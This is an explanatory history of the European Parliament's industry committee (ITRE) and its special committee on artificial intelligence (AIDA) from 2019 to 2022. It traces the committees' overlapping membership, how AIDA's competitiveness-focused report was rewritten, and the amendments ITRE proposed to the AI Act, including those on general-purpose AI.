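# The European Parliament's Industry Committee (ITRE) and the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AIDA), 2020–2022

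## Why Parliament created a special committee on AI, and who sat on both committees (2019–2020)

The European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber, does most of its detailed work in committees. Its Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) is permanent and amends draft laws in its field. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) existed only from September 2020 to March 2022. It could study and recommend but had no power over draft laws. Both committees worked on artificial intelligence while the EU was preparing the AI Act, the regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the Parliament and member governments adopted in 2024.

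Some politicians sat on both committees. AIDA's report, which the German member Axel Voss drafted, treated AI largely as a test of whether Europe could keep pace economically with the United States and China. ITRE's amendments to the AI Act show a related worry about keeping European companies competitive. It is not obvious that ITRE got this from AIDA, partly because ITRE was making similar arguments before AIDA existed.

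### How a committee gets its say

EU laws nearly always start with a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament sends the proposal to a standing committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft and negotiate the committee's text. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Other interested standing committees can send an opinion, a set of amendments that the lead committee is normally free to ignore. An associated committee has a stronger right to shape the parts of the draft in its own field (Rule 57 of the Parliament's rules at the time). The committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led work on the AI Act, with ITRE as an associated committee.

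Committees can also write own-initiative reports, which become non-binding resolutions if the full Parliament adopts them. A special committee can do no more than this. The European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*, a press statement of June 2020, states that special committees "cannot adopt legislative texts". A special committee's term ends after twelve months unless the Parliament extends it.

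The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, in which the legal duties on a system depend on the harm its use could do. The law bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires disclosure for things like chatbots, and leaves most other uses alone. Members of the Parliament were asking for a similar approach before either AIDA or the proposed Act existed. IMCO adopted a draft resolution calling for it on 23 January 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the Brussels news service Agence Europe. That spring the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) first debated the Commission's plans, and Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* reported broad support there for the approach.

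### ITRE's report of 2019

ITRE covers industrial policy, research, energy and much of digital policy, so it had a natural claim on AI, but other committees had claims too. Ashley Fox, the British conservative who was ITRE's rapporteur, told the plenary on 11 February 2019 that the Parliament had agreed the previous April to produce a report on AI and robotics, and then "spent the next six months arguing over who should be the lead committee", which he called "a shameful waste of time". Work began in October, which left four months. The debate is recorded on the Parliament's site under a Greek title, *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019). ITRE kept the lead, but Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists rapporteurs for separate opinions from Legal Affairs, Internal Market, Civil Liberties and Environment.

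The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. It had 192 paragraphs and ran to more than 60 pages, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'*. The European Parliament's official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, reports that members wanted greater investment to keep Europe competitive. They also wanted public-private partnerships, and public money concentrated on sectors where European industry had the best chance of leading globally, including health, energy, transport and cybersecurity.

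They said a comprehensive AI law "should be approached with caution", because sector-by-sector rules could fit industry's needs more closely. ITRE later moved away from this position. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), on the AI Act, opens with the rapporteur, the Bulgarian member Eva Maydell, welcoming a "horizontal" law, meaning one that applies across sectors.

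Besides measures for industry, the 2019 text asked for an ethical charter, for penalties for manipulating people's perceptions through personalised content, and for the Commission to consider a European agency that could audit high-impact algorithms. Rivalry with other powers was also plain in the debate. Michaela Šojdrová, a Czech member, spoke of competition, above all from China and America. Caroline Nagtegaal, a Dutch liberal, warned that if Europe did nothing, China would lead the world in AI by 2030. In a written statement, the Austrian member Barbara Kappel put the American share of the market at 33% and the Chinese share at 17%, and said Europe had to catch up.

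João Ferreira, a Portuguese member on the left, wanted the gains from automation to go into shorter working hours without loss of pay. Maydell also sent in a statement about automation, jobs and the need for education "with a capital E".

So ITRE was already using the competitiveness framing a year and a half before AIDA first met. Any resemblance between AIDA's 2022 report and ITRE's opinion of the same year may be partly because both drew on this earlier framing.

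### The bargaining over a new committee

*MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, an Agence Europe article from February 2020, reports that Klaus Welle, the Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, its former president, suggested a working group on digital issues and then championed a set of special committees. Manfred Weber, who led the centre-right European People's Party group (EPP), took up the idea and pressed for a committee on cancer. This account suggests that AIDA was not created in response to Fox's complaint, to give a single home to a subject that several committees were fighting over.

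The leaders of the three biggest groups then shared out the posts. Each group got first claim on the post of chair or rapporteur in one committee: the EPP in the committee on cancer, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) in the one on disinformation, and the liberals of Renew Europe in the one on AI. AI was a prominent topic at the time, but the timing and shape of AIDA also owed a good deal to this agreement.

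Many members disliked the plan because they feared the new bodies would take power from the standing committees. The Greens/EFA group felt this most strongly, but Agence Europe found members in all three big groups who agreed. The drafters tried to reassure them. In *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee*, Petitjean and Hansens described the terms under discussion that February: 30 to 35 members, a 12-month term, and at most a non-legislative own-initiative report. The new committee was not to encroach on the standing committees already active on AI, such as Legal Affairs, Industry (ITRE) and Consumer Protection.

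The groups then disagreed over the title. S&D wanted a committee on artificial intelligence alone, while Renew, which would hold the chair, wanted a broader mandate for digital affairs. Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, linked the dispute to work already under way on digital policy, above all on the coming Digital Services Act, where the groups had already divided up a set of own-initiative reports. A special committee with a wide digital remit would have overlapped with that work. The group leaders settled the matter against Renew on 11 June 2020. Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* reported that they did not extend the committee to digital business. The title still kept the words "in a digital age".

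### The mandate

The plenary voted to create AIDA on 18 June 2020, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament creates Subcommittee on Taxation, three special committees* confirms. The vote was 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions. This was the most abstentions for any of the three special committees voted on that day, compared with 56 for the committee on foreign interference and 8 for the cancer committee.

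According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*, the new committee had three tasks:

- to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, with thirteen fields named, among them jobs, education, health, the environment, defence, industry and energy;
- to investigate the challenge of deploying AI and "its contribution to business value and economic growth";
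- to analyse the strategy of countries outside the EU and what they could add to the EU's own actions.

That list includes industry and energy, two of the three fields in ITRE's name. The committees' subject matter therefore overlapped from the start, and AIDA could avoid intruding on ITRE's work only by leaving the legislation alone.

The three tasks focus on economics. They treat education, health and the environment as parts of "the EU economy", and none mentions fundamental rights. Rights do appear elsewhere in the decision. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, quoted a passage in which members asked for a "human-centric" digital transition that respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The VPH Institute, an association for computer modelling in medicine, printed a fuller version of the tasks, in which AIDA is to study the "approach" of other countries and how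 they might complement EU action, which is closer to diplomacy than to rivalry. The mandate gave AIDA a reason to write about growth, but the emphasis on falling behind America and China came later, when the report was written and amended.

One further duty defined AIDA's relation to ITRE. AIDA had to submit to the responsible standing committees an evaluation setting out common EU objectives for the medium and long term and the main steps towards them. Its starting point was a package of Commission papers from February 2020, including the White Paper on AI and the European data strategy. Formally, AIDA would study the subject and hand over its findings, and the standing committees would legislate. The summary of the decision contains no duty on the standing committees to use what they received.

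AIDA met for the first time on 23 September 2020 and elected Dragoș Tudorache (Renew, Romania) as chair by acclamation. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* names four vice-chairs: Miapetra Kumpula-Natri (S&D, Finland), Birgit Sippel (S&D, Germany), Geoffroy Didier (EPP, France) and Edina Tóth (EPP, Hungary). It describes Tudorache's stated first priority as AI that works for citizens' wellbeing, which meant protecting rights, removing bias and helping business thrive.

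AIDA's original twelve-month mandate proved too short. Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported that the Parliament announced a six-month extension on 9 March 2021. This moved the end of the mandate to 23 March 2022, and AIDA voted on its report on 22 March.

### Who sat on both committees

The firmest evidence of overlap comes from two roll calls. The minutes of AIDA's last vote, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), list 33 voters, and the roll call attached to ITRE's opinion on the AI Act, from 14 June 2022, lists 63. Six people are in both: Maria da Graça Carvalho, Pilar del Castillo Vera, Eva Maydell, Dan Nica, Susana Solís Pérez and Alessandra Basso. They make up almost a fifth of the AIDA voters and just under a tenth of the ITRE voters. Each list also includes a Hahn, but Svenja Hahn of AIDA and Henrike Hahn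 of ITRE are different people.

Of these six, Carvalho, del Castillo Vera and Maydell are listed as full members in both committees' papers. Solís Pérez was a full member of AIDA and a substitute in ITRE. Basso had the weakest link to ITRE, where she voted under a rule that lets a group send another of its members to a meeting when its usual members are absent. She abstained on AIDA's report and supported ITRE's opinion, while the other five supported both.

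Roll calls and attendance sheets, however, record only those who took part on a given day, and they are not reliable even for that day. Nica and Solís Pérez both voted on AIDA's report, but neither is on the attendance sheet in the same minutes, so it is unclear whether Nica held a full seat or stood in for a colleague. Similarly, ITRE's papers record a vote by Ivo Hristov but do not list him as present.

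Other records add at least four names. The most important is Kumpula-Natri, AIDA's first vice-chair. She sat in ITRE and represented the S&D group on ITRE's AI Act opinion, according to OpenForum Europe's speaker profile, *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*. She did not take part in ITRE's final vote. Angelika Niebler voted in ITRE as a full member and is listed as an AIDA substitute in an EPP Group brochure on AIDA's work. The brochure also lists Henna Virkkunen as a substitute. She had been a member of ITRE since 2014, according to Euronews (2024), but missed both votes. Elena Kountoura, of The Left group, appears as an AIDA member in the minutes of a March 2021 joint hearing, the European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l'IA* (2021), and voted in ITRE as a substitute fifteen months later.

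| Member | Group | Place in AIDA | Place in ITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria da Graça Carvalho | EPP | Member; voted | Member; voted |
| Pilar del Castillo Vera | EPP | Member; voted | Member; voted |
| Eva Maydell | EPP | Member and group coordinator; voted | Member and rapporteur; voted |
| Dan Nica | S&D | Voted; status unclear | Member; voted |
| Susana Solís Pérez | Renew | Member; voted | Substitute; voted |
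| Alessandra Basso | ID (far right) | Member; voted | Stand-in for the meeting; voted |
| Miapetra Kumpula-Natri | S&D | First vice-chair; voted | Group's negotiator on the opinion; did not vote |
| Angelika Niebler | EPP | Substitute; did not vote | Member; voted |
| Henna Virkkunen | EPP | Substitute; did not vote | Member; did not vote |
| Elena Kountoura | The Left | Member in 2021; did not vote | Substitute; voted |

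At least ten MEPs sat on both committees. The table omits Tóth, the AIDA vice-chair, and Massimiliano Salini, an EPP substitute on AIDA, because neither took part in ITRE's vote. However, the cases of Kumpula-Natri and Virkkunen show that absence from the vote is weak evidence that an MEP was not on ITRE.

The jobs these people held probably mattered more than how many of them there were. Maydell was the EPP's coordinator in AIDA, the member who organises a group's line in a committee, and she then wrote ITRE's opinion on the AI Act. The S&D's negotiator in ITRE was AIDA's first vice-chair. So the Parliament's two largest groups both had a senior AIDA member handling the AI Act in ITRE.

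Voss, AIDA's rapporteur, sat on the Legal Affairs Committee and wrote its opinion on the AI Act. He is not in ITRE's list of members and substitutes, so he did not link the two committees. Tudorache became co-rapporteur on the AI Act for LIBE, alongside Brando Benifei for IMCO, who had also been a member of AIDA. Together they led the Parliament's work on the whole law, so anything learned in AIDA could reach the text much more directly through them than through ITRE.

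Legal Affairs also had close ties to AIDA. On 20 October 2020, days before AIDA's first working meeting, the Parliament adopted three AI resolutions from that committee, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. Their rapporteurs, Ibán García del Blanco, Voss and Stéphane Séjourné, all sat on AIDA.

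## How AIDA's report came to be about competitiveness, and how it was rewritten (March 2021–May 2022)

AIDA spent much of 2021 taking evidence from outside experts. It held some hearings jointly with standing committees, including those on foreign affairs, agriculture, economic affairs, transport and employment. There is no sign of a joint hearing with ITRE, even when AIDA took up AI and competitiveness, the subject closest to ITRE's work, on 23 March 2021. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* names the agriculture committee as a partner in the hearing of 14 June 2021, but the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI and Competitiveness'* (2021) mentions only AIDA.

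AIDA also appears to have held its September hearing on data without the involvement of ITRE as a committee. Individual ITRE members could still hear the evidence. Kumpula-Natri, who sat on both committees, gave opening remarks, according to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021).

### The competitiveness hearing

Voss shared the competitiveness framing with Tudorache, AIDA's liberal chair, who had used it more than seven months before Voss presented his draft. In the Parliament's press statement in March, Tudorache said that those who were digitally competitive would become "the new 'digital superpowers'" and that the others would fall behind "no matter what their relative position is now".

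The experts at the hearing gave more mixed advice. The working paper presents a selection of their arguments, not AIDA's own position. They worried about over-regulation mainly for start-ups and other small firms, because large companies adapt to new rules more easily. They suggested objective criteria that could apply across sectors, with certification and independent audits for "truly high risk applications", and did not recommend that Europe copy the American practice of regulating sector by sector.

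They also wanted legal certainty, because companies would not risk research budgets or venture capital while the law stayed unclear. To make experiments easier, they proposed "legal sandboxes", an early form of the regulatory sandbox. More contentiously, they suggested that EU law on personal data might have to change, and that Europe should do more to support facial recognition because companies would otherwise develop it elsewhere without proper oversight. Both suggestions later appeared in Voss's draft.

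But the paper's first finding is a warning that AI policy "cannot only be framed in terms of economic competitiveness", because organisations were mainly using AI to automate decisions. Faster decisions could raise productivity, but people might lose some control over the outcome, and biased data could lead to discrimination. Speakers also thought competition might worsen this loss of control. AIDA had therefore heard a case against the competitiveness framing well before Voss wrote his draft, and he listed this working paper among his references.

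### Voss's draft

Voss presented the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) to AIDA on 9 November 2021. Its longest analytical chapter follows the main hearings, with case studies on six subjects: health, the environment, security, competitiveness, democracy and jobs.

The next chapter compares the EU with the United States and China, and the recommendations follow under the heading "Roadmap for becoming a global leader". AIDA's mandate required it to study other countries' strategies, so Voss had good grounds for the comparison. But he chose to build the recommendations around it, and that choice probably did more than any single sentence to make the report about competitiveness.

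He said the "global tech race" had become "a fight for survival for the EU", which would end up as "a digital colony of China, the US and other states" unless it acted quickly. He said Europe was "on the losing side" and that its high wages and generous welfare systems depended on its ability to compete with the rest of the world.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022) reported that the progressive groups objected that the narrative dwelt too much on international competition, in which the EU was inevitably falling behind. Members tabled at least 1,108 amendments and debated them on 13 January 2022. By the time AIDA voted in March, the text had grown from 165 paragraphs to 304. Not all of the new text came from Voss's critics. A character limit had forced him to leave out many of his own recommendations, and he had announced that he would put them back as amendments.

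### What AIDA changed

AIDA adopted its *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) on 22 March 2022. Its members had removed Voss's references to a fight for survival and a digital colony from the paragraph where he had put them. They instead called competition for technological leadership "a priority in the EU", which might otherwise have to follow "rules and standards set by others". They also gave a less bleak account of Europe's position, changing Voss's claim that the EU was behind its rivals in "virtually every category" to "many categories" and noting its strength in research, industrial software and robotics. They corrected his figure for AI's contribution to the world economy by 2030 from EUR 11 billion to EUR 11 trillion.

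The calmer paragraph still makes much the same claim, that Europe must act fast or follow rules set by others. The members added "economic competitiveness" to the list of things at risk, alongside fundamental rights. Although the critics changed the tone a good deal, the structure stayed mostly the same. The members kept the chapter comparing Europe with America and China and the heading about becoming a global leader.

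The changes on risk were more substantial. Voss had called the vast majority of AI systems "almost or even completely risk-free" and wanted regulation only for "a very small number" of uses. In the final version, AIDA described the majority as "low-risk" and said that "some" uses needed regulation. It also added the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers may act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. Voss had wanted AI's benefits to guide regulation and public communication, whereas AIDA wanted both the benefits and the risks to guide them.

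The treatment of superintelligence changed less. Voss had written that many fears about AI rested on "hypothetical concepts" such as general AI, superintelligence and the singularity, and that there were "significant doubts" whether anyone could ever build such systems. AIDA kept the argument but cut the word "significant". It also replaced his mention of machines that might break free from human control with a milder reference to machines that might outperform human intelligence in many areas. It added that lawmakers had to deal with harms from systems already in use, such as racial and sex discrimination.

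The critics moved the passage towards current harms, and neither side used it to ask for preparation for more general systems. AIDA also kept Voss's description of AI as a tool for narrow tasks "such as chess or image recognition", which general-purpose chatbots made out of date within a year.

Several smaller changes went in the same direction:

| Subject | Voss's draft | AIDA's adopted text |
|---|---|---|
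| Low-risk systems | Companies should regulate themselves | Users may often need transparency rules |
| Dealings between businesses | Small firms would benefit from an exclusion from new legal duties | Small firms may need legal protection from dominant companies |
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | Can be "highly appropriate and beneficial" | Could be either damaging or beneficial |
| Surveillance of workers | A cause for concern | Condemned; "should not be allowed" |
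| Scoring of citizens | Against European values if unrestricted and on a large scale | Against European values in any form, including by private companies |
| Removing bias from AI | Efforts to do so completely are "frequently misguided" | Not always fully possible, but the EU should consider early human rights checks |
| Military AI | Exempt from civilian AI law, so as not to fall behind adversaries | Strict human control, and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons |

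### Data protection, an AI agency and sandboxes

The groups disagreed most visibly about data protection. In the January debate, they differed over how the coming AI law should fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*.

Voss thought the GDPR was hindering European AI. He blamed its consent rules for delays in medical research. He also argued that self-directed AI systems were "at odds with" some of its principles, including purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, and data minimisation, which limits collection to what is necessary. One of the recommendations he had held back for lack of space was a limited revision of the GDPR that would replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which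 users would decide how others could use their data.

AIDA shifted these complaints from the law itself to how national authorities applied it. It asked for "uniform implementation of the GDPR", clearer guidance and better-equipped authorities. The members still accepted that legal uncertainty and poor cooperation sometimes slowed health research. Voss had listed "strict data protection rules" among the burdens on European developers, but the members blamed the incomplete single market instead.

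The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) records some members' positions in this bargaining. Voss and other EPP members proposed a paragraph on learning from "GDPR flaws such as its low-compliance rate". In the same paragraph, they called for quicker alternatives to legislation because technology changes faster than law. AIDA kept this second point but dropped the criticism of the GDPR.

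The groups also split over who should enforce AI law. Voss wanted a board made up of national authorities and EU bodies, and opposed "a costly new EU Agency for AI". Several S&D members, including Kumpula-Natri, wanted the agency. They argued that the work needed many kinds of expertise and that one body would prevent fragmentation between countries. Several Renew members "strongly" preferred the board and asked for private-sector seats on it. Tudorache, also from Renew, proposed deleting the criticism of an agency. The members eventually reduced the paragraph to a call for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU, without mentioning a board or an agency.

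Sandboxes were much less contentious. Voss's amendment described them as places to experiment "outside the strict application of regulatory rules" and to challenge existing legislation. Damian Boeselager, a German member, tabled nearly the same words for the Greens. AIDA adopted the idea but left out both phrases, and in its report sandboxes are supervised spaces for testing systems before they go on sale.

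All five EPP members known to have sat on both AIDA and ITRE (Carvalho, del Castillo Vera, Maydell, Niebler and Virkkunen) signed Voss's version. Their signatures are better evidence of a link between the committees than shared membership alone, because they tie these members to a specific proposal six months before ITRE voted on the AI Act. But this evidence is limited, because the Greens' amendment shows that sandboxes also appealed to people well outside this group.

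### The argument AIDA adopted

The argument in the adopted report begins with the claim that Europe has fallen behind. Only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. In 2020, only 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI. The United States and China accounted for more than 80% of the EUR 25 billion in annual equity investment in AI and blockchain, and the EU for 7%. Public investment in AI was about EUR 1 billion a year in the EU, compared with EUR 5.1 billion in the United States and up to EUR 6.8 billion in China.

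Some of these numbers are less precise than they look, because the equity figures combine AI with blockchain and the EUR 1 billion figure dates from 2018. The same paragraph gives the EU's investment in AI in 2019 as between EUR 7.9 billion and EUR 9 billion, 39% more than the year before. Still, it is hard to dispute that there was a large gap in private investment.

The next claim is that whoever leads in the technology will set its standards. On this view, the gap in investment endangered democracy as well as growth, because "non-democratic actors" might write the standards Europeans had to live with if Europe stayed behind. China had already signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries through its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of investment abroad, and AIDA thought several of those standards conflicted with human rights.

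This step is the weakest part of the argument. AIDA itself said that the EU was ahead on regulation, and hoped that passing the first AI law would give it "a first-mover advantage" in setting international standards. Voss's draft had cited the GDPR as a precedent. Companies and governments outside Europe adopted parts of that law because the EU was a large market, although few of the leading digital companies were European. So Europe does not automatically lose influence over the rules for a technology when it is economically weak in that technology. Technical standards may be different, because the companies that build a technology often help to write them, but AIDA mostly treated laws and technical standards together.

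As remedies, the members wanted much more investment and asked governments to keep their promise to spend 3% of GDP on research and development. The EU had spent 2.32% in 2020 and the United States 3.08%. They also called for common European "data spaces", voluntary data sharing between companies, and the release of government data, ideally for free.

They also wanted to complete the single market, since 27 national AI strategies and conflicting readings of EU law made it harder for a company to expand across borders. They therefore wanted new digital laws to be regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Those laws should be strict only for high-risk uses, with risk judged by how people actually use a system and by how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be.

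It is unclear how much the last remedy would help with the original problem. AIDA lists regulatory burden among the causes of Europe's lag behind America and China, along with shortages of capital, skills, data and infrastructure, but does not estimate how much of the gap regulation explains.

### Fundamental rights and the request to other committees

AIDA accompanied this argument with a good deal of language about rights. Voss had already written that the individual should stay at the centre of "all political considerations". The members amended the sentence to put the protection of fundamental rights at the centre too, and to cover legislation as well. They wanted Europe to become more competitive while "simultaneously ensuring" rights and the rule of law.

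In many places, though, members presented rights as a means to economic goals. They wrote that ethical safeguards would increase trust and so lead citizens to embrace AI's benefits, and that trustworthiness would give EU companies a competitive advantage. In the passages on monitoring workers and scoring citizens, however, AIDA rejected uses of AI regardless of their economic value.

The changes to the closing paragraphs matter for ITRE. Voss had said that the Parliament needed "an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers", which would have taken work from the standing committees. Until it was set up, he wanted existing committees to follow up on particular parts of the roadmap. He named ITRE in four places, on the regulatory environment, digital infrastructure, skills, and public services and health.

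The final version of this passage drops the proposed committee and no longer names any others. Paragraph 297 asks the Commission, the member states and the Parliament, "including its relevant committees", to follow up on the recommendations. ITRE was relevant to much of the roadmap, but the request gave it no specific task or deadline.

### The votes

AIDA adopted the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Every EPP, S&D, Renew and Green member who voted supported it, along with two members who belonged to no group. The two votes against came from The Left. Three members of the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group to the right of the EPP, abstained, as did three members of the far-right ID group.

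The plenary adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. As in committee, a little over three-quarters were in favour. Judging by the European Parliament's official summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, the core of the argument remained intact.

The report's supporters stressed different things. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian member of Renew, spoke of AI that would serve people "while respecting their privacy" and said Europe had to invest far more to have competitive products, according to the ALDE Party's *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022). The S&D and Green members of AIDA had evidently won enough changes to vote for the report, whose first draft progressives had attacked.

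The roll call does not record why members voted against or abstained. The Left's votes against may reflect the same objection to the narrative, but the group does not seem to have opposed Voss on everything. Its amendment on enforcement kept his preference for a board over a new agency.

Voss had conceded some of his wording but still held the view behind it. In the final plenary debate, he told members that if Europe lost its leading position, it would resign itself "to the status of digital colonies", as quoted in Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

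## What ITRE asked for in the AI Act (December 2021–June 2022)

While AIDA held its hearings, the standing committees argued over who would write the Parliament's version of the AI Act. The Parliament first gave the proposal to IMCO, in June 2021. ITRE and Legal Affairs both challenged IMCO for the lead, and LIBE asked to share it, according to the minutes of an IMCO meeting (European Parliament, *Pöytäkirja*, 2022).

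In October the committee chairs recommended that IMCO lead jointly with Legal Affairs, Voss's committee. The leaders of the political groups overruled them on 1 December and replaced Legal Affairs with LIBE, Tudorache's committee. Under both plans, ITRE was an associated committee with "exclusive and shared competences". The Parliament announced the arrangement in plenary on 16 December. Under Rule 57, the lead committees had to accept ITRE's amendments without a vote where ITRE had exclusive competence, but ITRE had to negotiate where competence was shared.

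The minutes do not list the articles ITRE was responsible for. Its rapporteur, Eva Maydell, described the definition of AI in Article 3 as a shared competence, but the rest is a guess based on what ITRE amended. Her draft covered most of the law, while ITRE's final opinion dealt mainly with scope and definitions, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, standards and conformity checks, registration, sandboxes, small firms and the planned European AI Board.

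ITRE dropped Maydell's amendments on human oversight and on labelling deep fakes. According to *AI regulation* (2022), a report by the German news service Table.Media, the Legal Affairs Committee had exclusive competence over transparency and human supervision. ITRE may therefore have dropped some of the amendments because they belonged to another committee, not because its members disliked them.

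At least three AIDA members wrote opinions on the Act. Voss wrote for Legal Affairs, Solís Pérez for the Environment Committee, and Maydell, the AIDA coordinator for Voss's party group, for ITRE. The European Parliament (2022) lists all three in its minutes of a March 2022 hearing.

### The order of events

The two committees' work overlapped closely:

| Date | AIDA's report | ITRE's opinion |
|---|---|---|
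| 9 November 2021 | Voss presents his draft | |
| 16 December 2021 | | Parliament announces ITRE's role |
| 11 January 2022 | | ITRE appoints Maydell |
| 13 January 2022 | Members debate amendments | |
| 3 March 2022 | | Date of Maydell's draft |
| 21 March 2022 | | ITRE discusses the AI Act |
| 22 March 2022 | AIDA adopts the report | |
| 28 March 2022 | | Deadline for members' amendments |
| 3 May 2022 | Plenary adopts the report | |
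| 14 June 2022 | | ITRE adopts the opinion, 61 to 2 |

The EPP had chosen Maydell before her formal appointment. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) named her on 17 December, the day after the plenary announcement.

Her draft predates AIDA's adopted report by 19 days, so she cannot have taken anything from the final text. She could have drawn on Voss's draft, the amendments she and others had tabled to it, and the negotiations she took part in as coordinator.

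The other ITRE members had six days between AIDA's vote and their own deadline for amendments, and another eleven weeks before they voted, so they could have used AIDA's report to change Maydell's draft. But most of the large changes they made removed help for industry or added safeguards, which would be surprising if they were acting on AIDA's worries about competitiveness.

### The definition, research and data

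Maydell proposed 126 amendments in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). The final opinion has 83.

The definition of AI determined what the Act would cover, and it was the main topic when the committees debated the Act on 21 March, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to strike a balance on definition of artificial intelligence systems* (2022). The Commission had defined an AI system as software built with any of the techniques on an attached list, which included statistical methods. Maydell thought this risked covering ordinary software. She preferred the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

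She argued that businesses should not face one definition inside the EU and another outside it. She added that the EU could not "alienate our allies" if the Act was to become a global standard.

ITRE accepted most of this but restored the word "content", which the Commission had listed among the outputs of AI and Maydell had left out. It also removed the list of techniques from the definition but kept the list itself and the Commission's power to update it, which left the list's purpose unclear.

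Maydell wanted to exempt research and development that did not lead to a product on the market. She admitted that the Commission's proposal already did this and said her amendment only clarified the point. ITRE added a condition that exempt research must not violate fundamental rights. It also added a second exemption, for systems that organisations develop and use solely for scientific research "in the general interest of the Union".

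The amendments on data would have made more practical difference. The Commission wanted the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Maydell objected that no one could produce a data set without errors, and that a legal promise of perfect data might give users false confidence in a system. She proposed that developers make their best efforts and check for errors "in accordance with industry standards".

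ITRE kept the best-efforts rule but cut the reference to industry standards, which would have let companies largely set the standard they were judged by. Developers would instead have had to check for errors in light of the system's purpose. ITRE also let companies rely on assurances from outside data suppliers about some aspects of quality. It did not take up Maydell's proposal to move breaches of the data rules into a lower band of fines, capped at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

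### Benchmarks, sandboxes and small firms

The proposed Act required high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Maydell pointed out that Europe had no common way of measuring either. Standards bodies could set the required levels, but someone had to work out how to test whether a system met them. She therefore wanted the AI Board to set up a common European benchmarking authority, perhaps a "European Benchmarking Institute", and named a French laboratory and an American government institute as models.

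ITRE reduced this to a duty on the Board to bring national measurement bodies together and issue non-binding guidance. The introduction to the opinion still calls for the authority.

Sandboxes were, in Maydell's words, "by far, one of the biggest focuses". The Commission had left it to national governments to set them up. Maydell feared that companies would shop around for the most convenient country, and she wanted a single programme under the Commission. A new Annex IXa described what it would offer:

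- help with compliance, certification and standards, along with contacts to investors and grant schemes;
- one type of sandbox for AI in physical products and another for stand-alone software;
- software tools for testing a system's accuracy, robustness and security while its developers were still designing it.

Her explanation of this proposal contains the clearest competitiveness argument in the draft. She wrote that sandboxes would help European companies grow where they were strong and "catch up to competitors in areas where needed", without protectionism. But her sandboxes were meant to help companies comply with the law. They did not offer the looser rules that Voss had wanted in the AIDA amendment she had signed.

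ITRE kept the programme and gave national authorities a larger role. The committee added help with assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, and called mandatory sandboxes in every country a desirable next step. It also gave priority access to small firms and start-ups "established in the Union", a restriction that was not in Maydell's draft.

Cost was the main worry for small firms. Maydell cited Commission estimates that compliance and certification would cost a small firm with a high-risk system roughly €9,500 to €14,500, excluding consultants and internal work. She proposed lower certification fees, simpler documentation, a month to supply missing information before being fined, and the use of existing public funds to reduce costs. ITRE kept the lower fees and told the Commission to monitor costs and work with governments to reduce them. It dropped the other three measures.

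ITRE added the advisory council at the committee stage. Maydell had wanted the Board to invite developers and small firms to meetings where appropriate, and to hold regular talks with the Commission's existing expert group on AI. The committee instead asked for a permanent council with members from industry, research, civil society and standards bodies, covering every EU country. The council would send a representative to Board meetings and publish its recommendations.

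### General-purpose AI

Maydell's most consequential proposal was about systems that can do many different jobs. Her draft gave image recognition, video generation, question answering and translation as examples.

The Commission had based the Act on a system's "intended purpose". Software for sorting job applications, for example, was high-risk because its maker intended it for that use. Maydell reasoned, in recital 70a and a new Article 28a, that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so its developer could not carry out duties, such as risk management, that depend on knowing how it will be used. She concluded that selling such a system should not bring it under the Act at all.

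The duties would instead fall on whoever put the system to a regulated use. If a small company built a recruitment tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the small company would count as the provider and have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The same rule would apply to open-source models.

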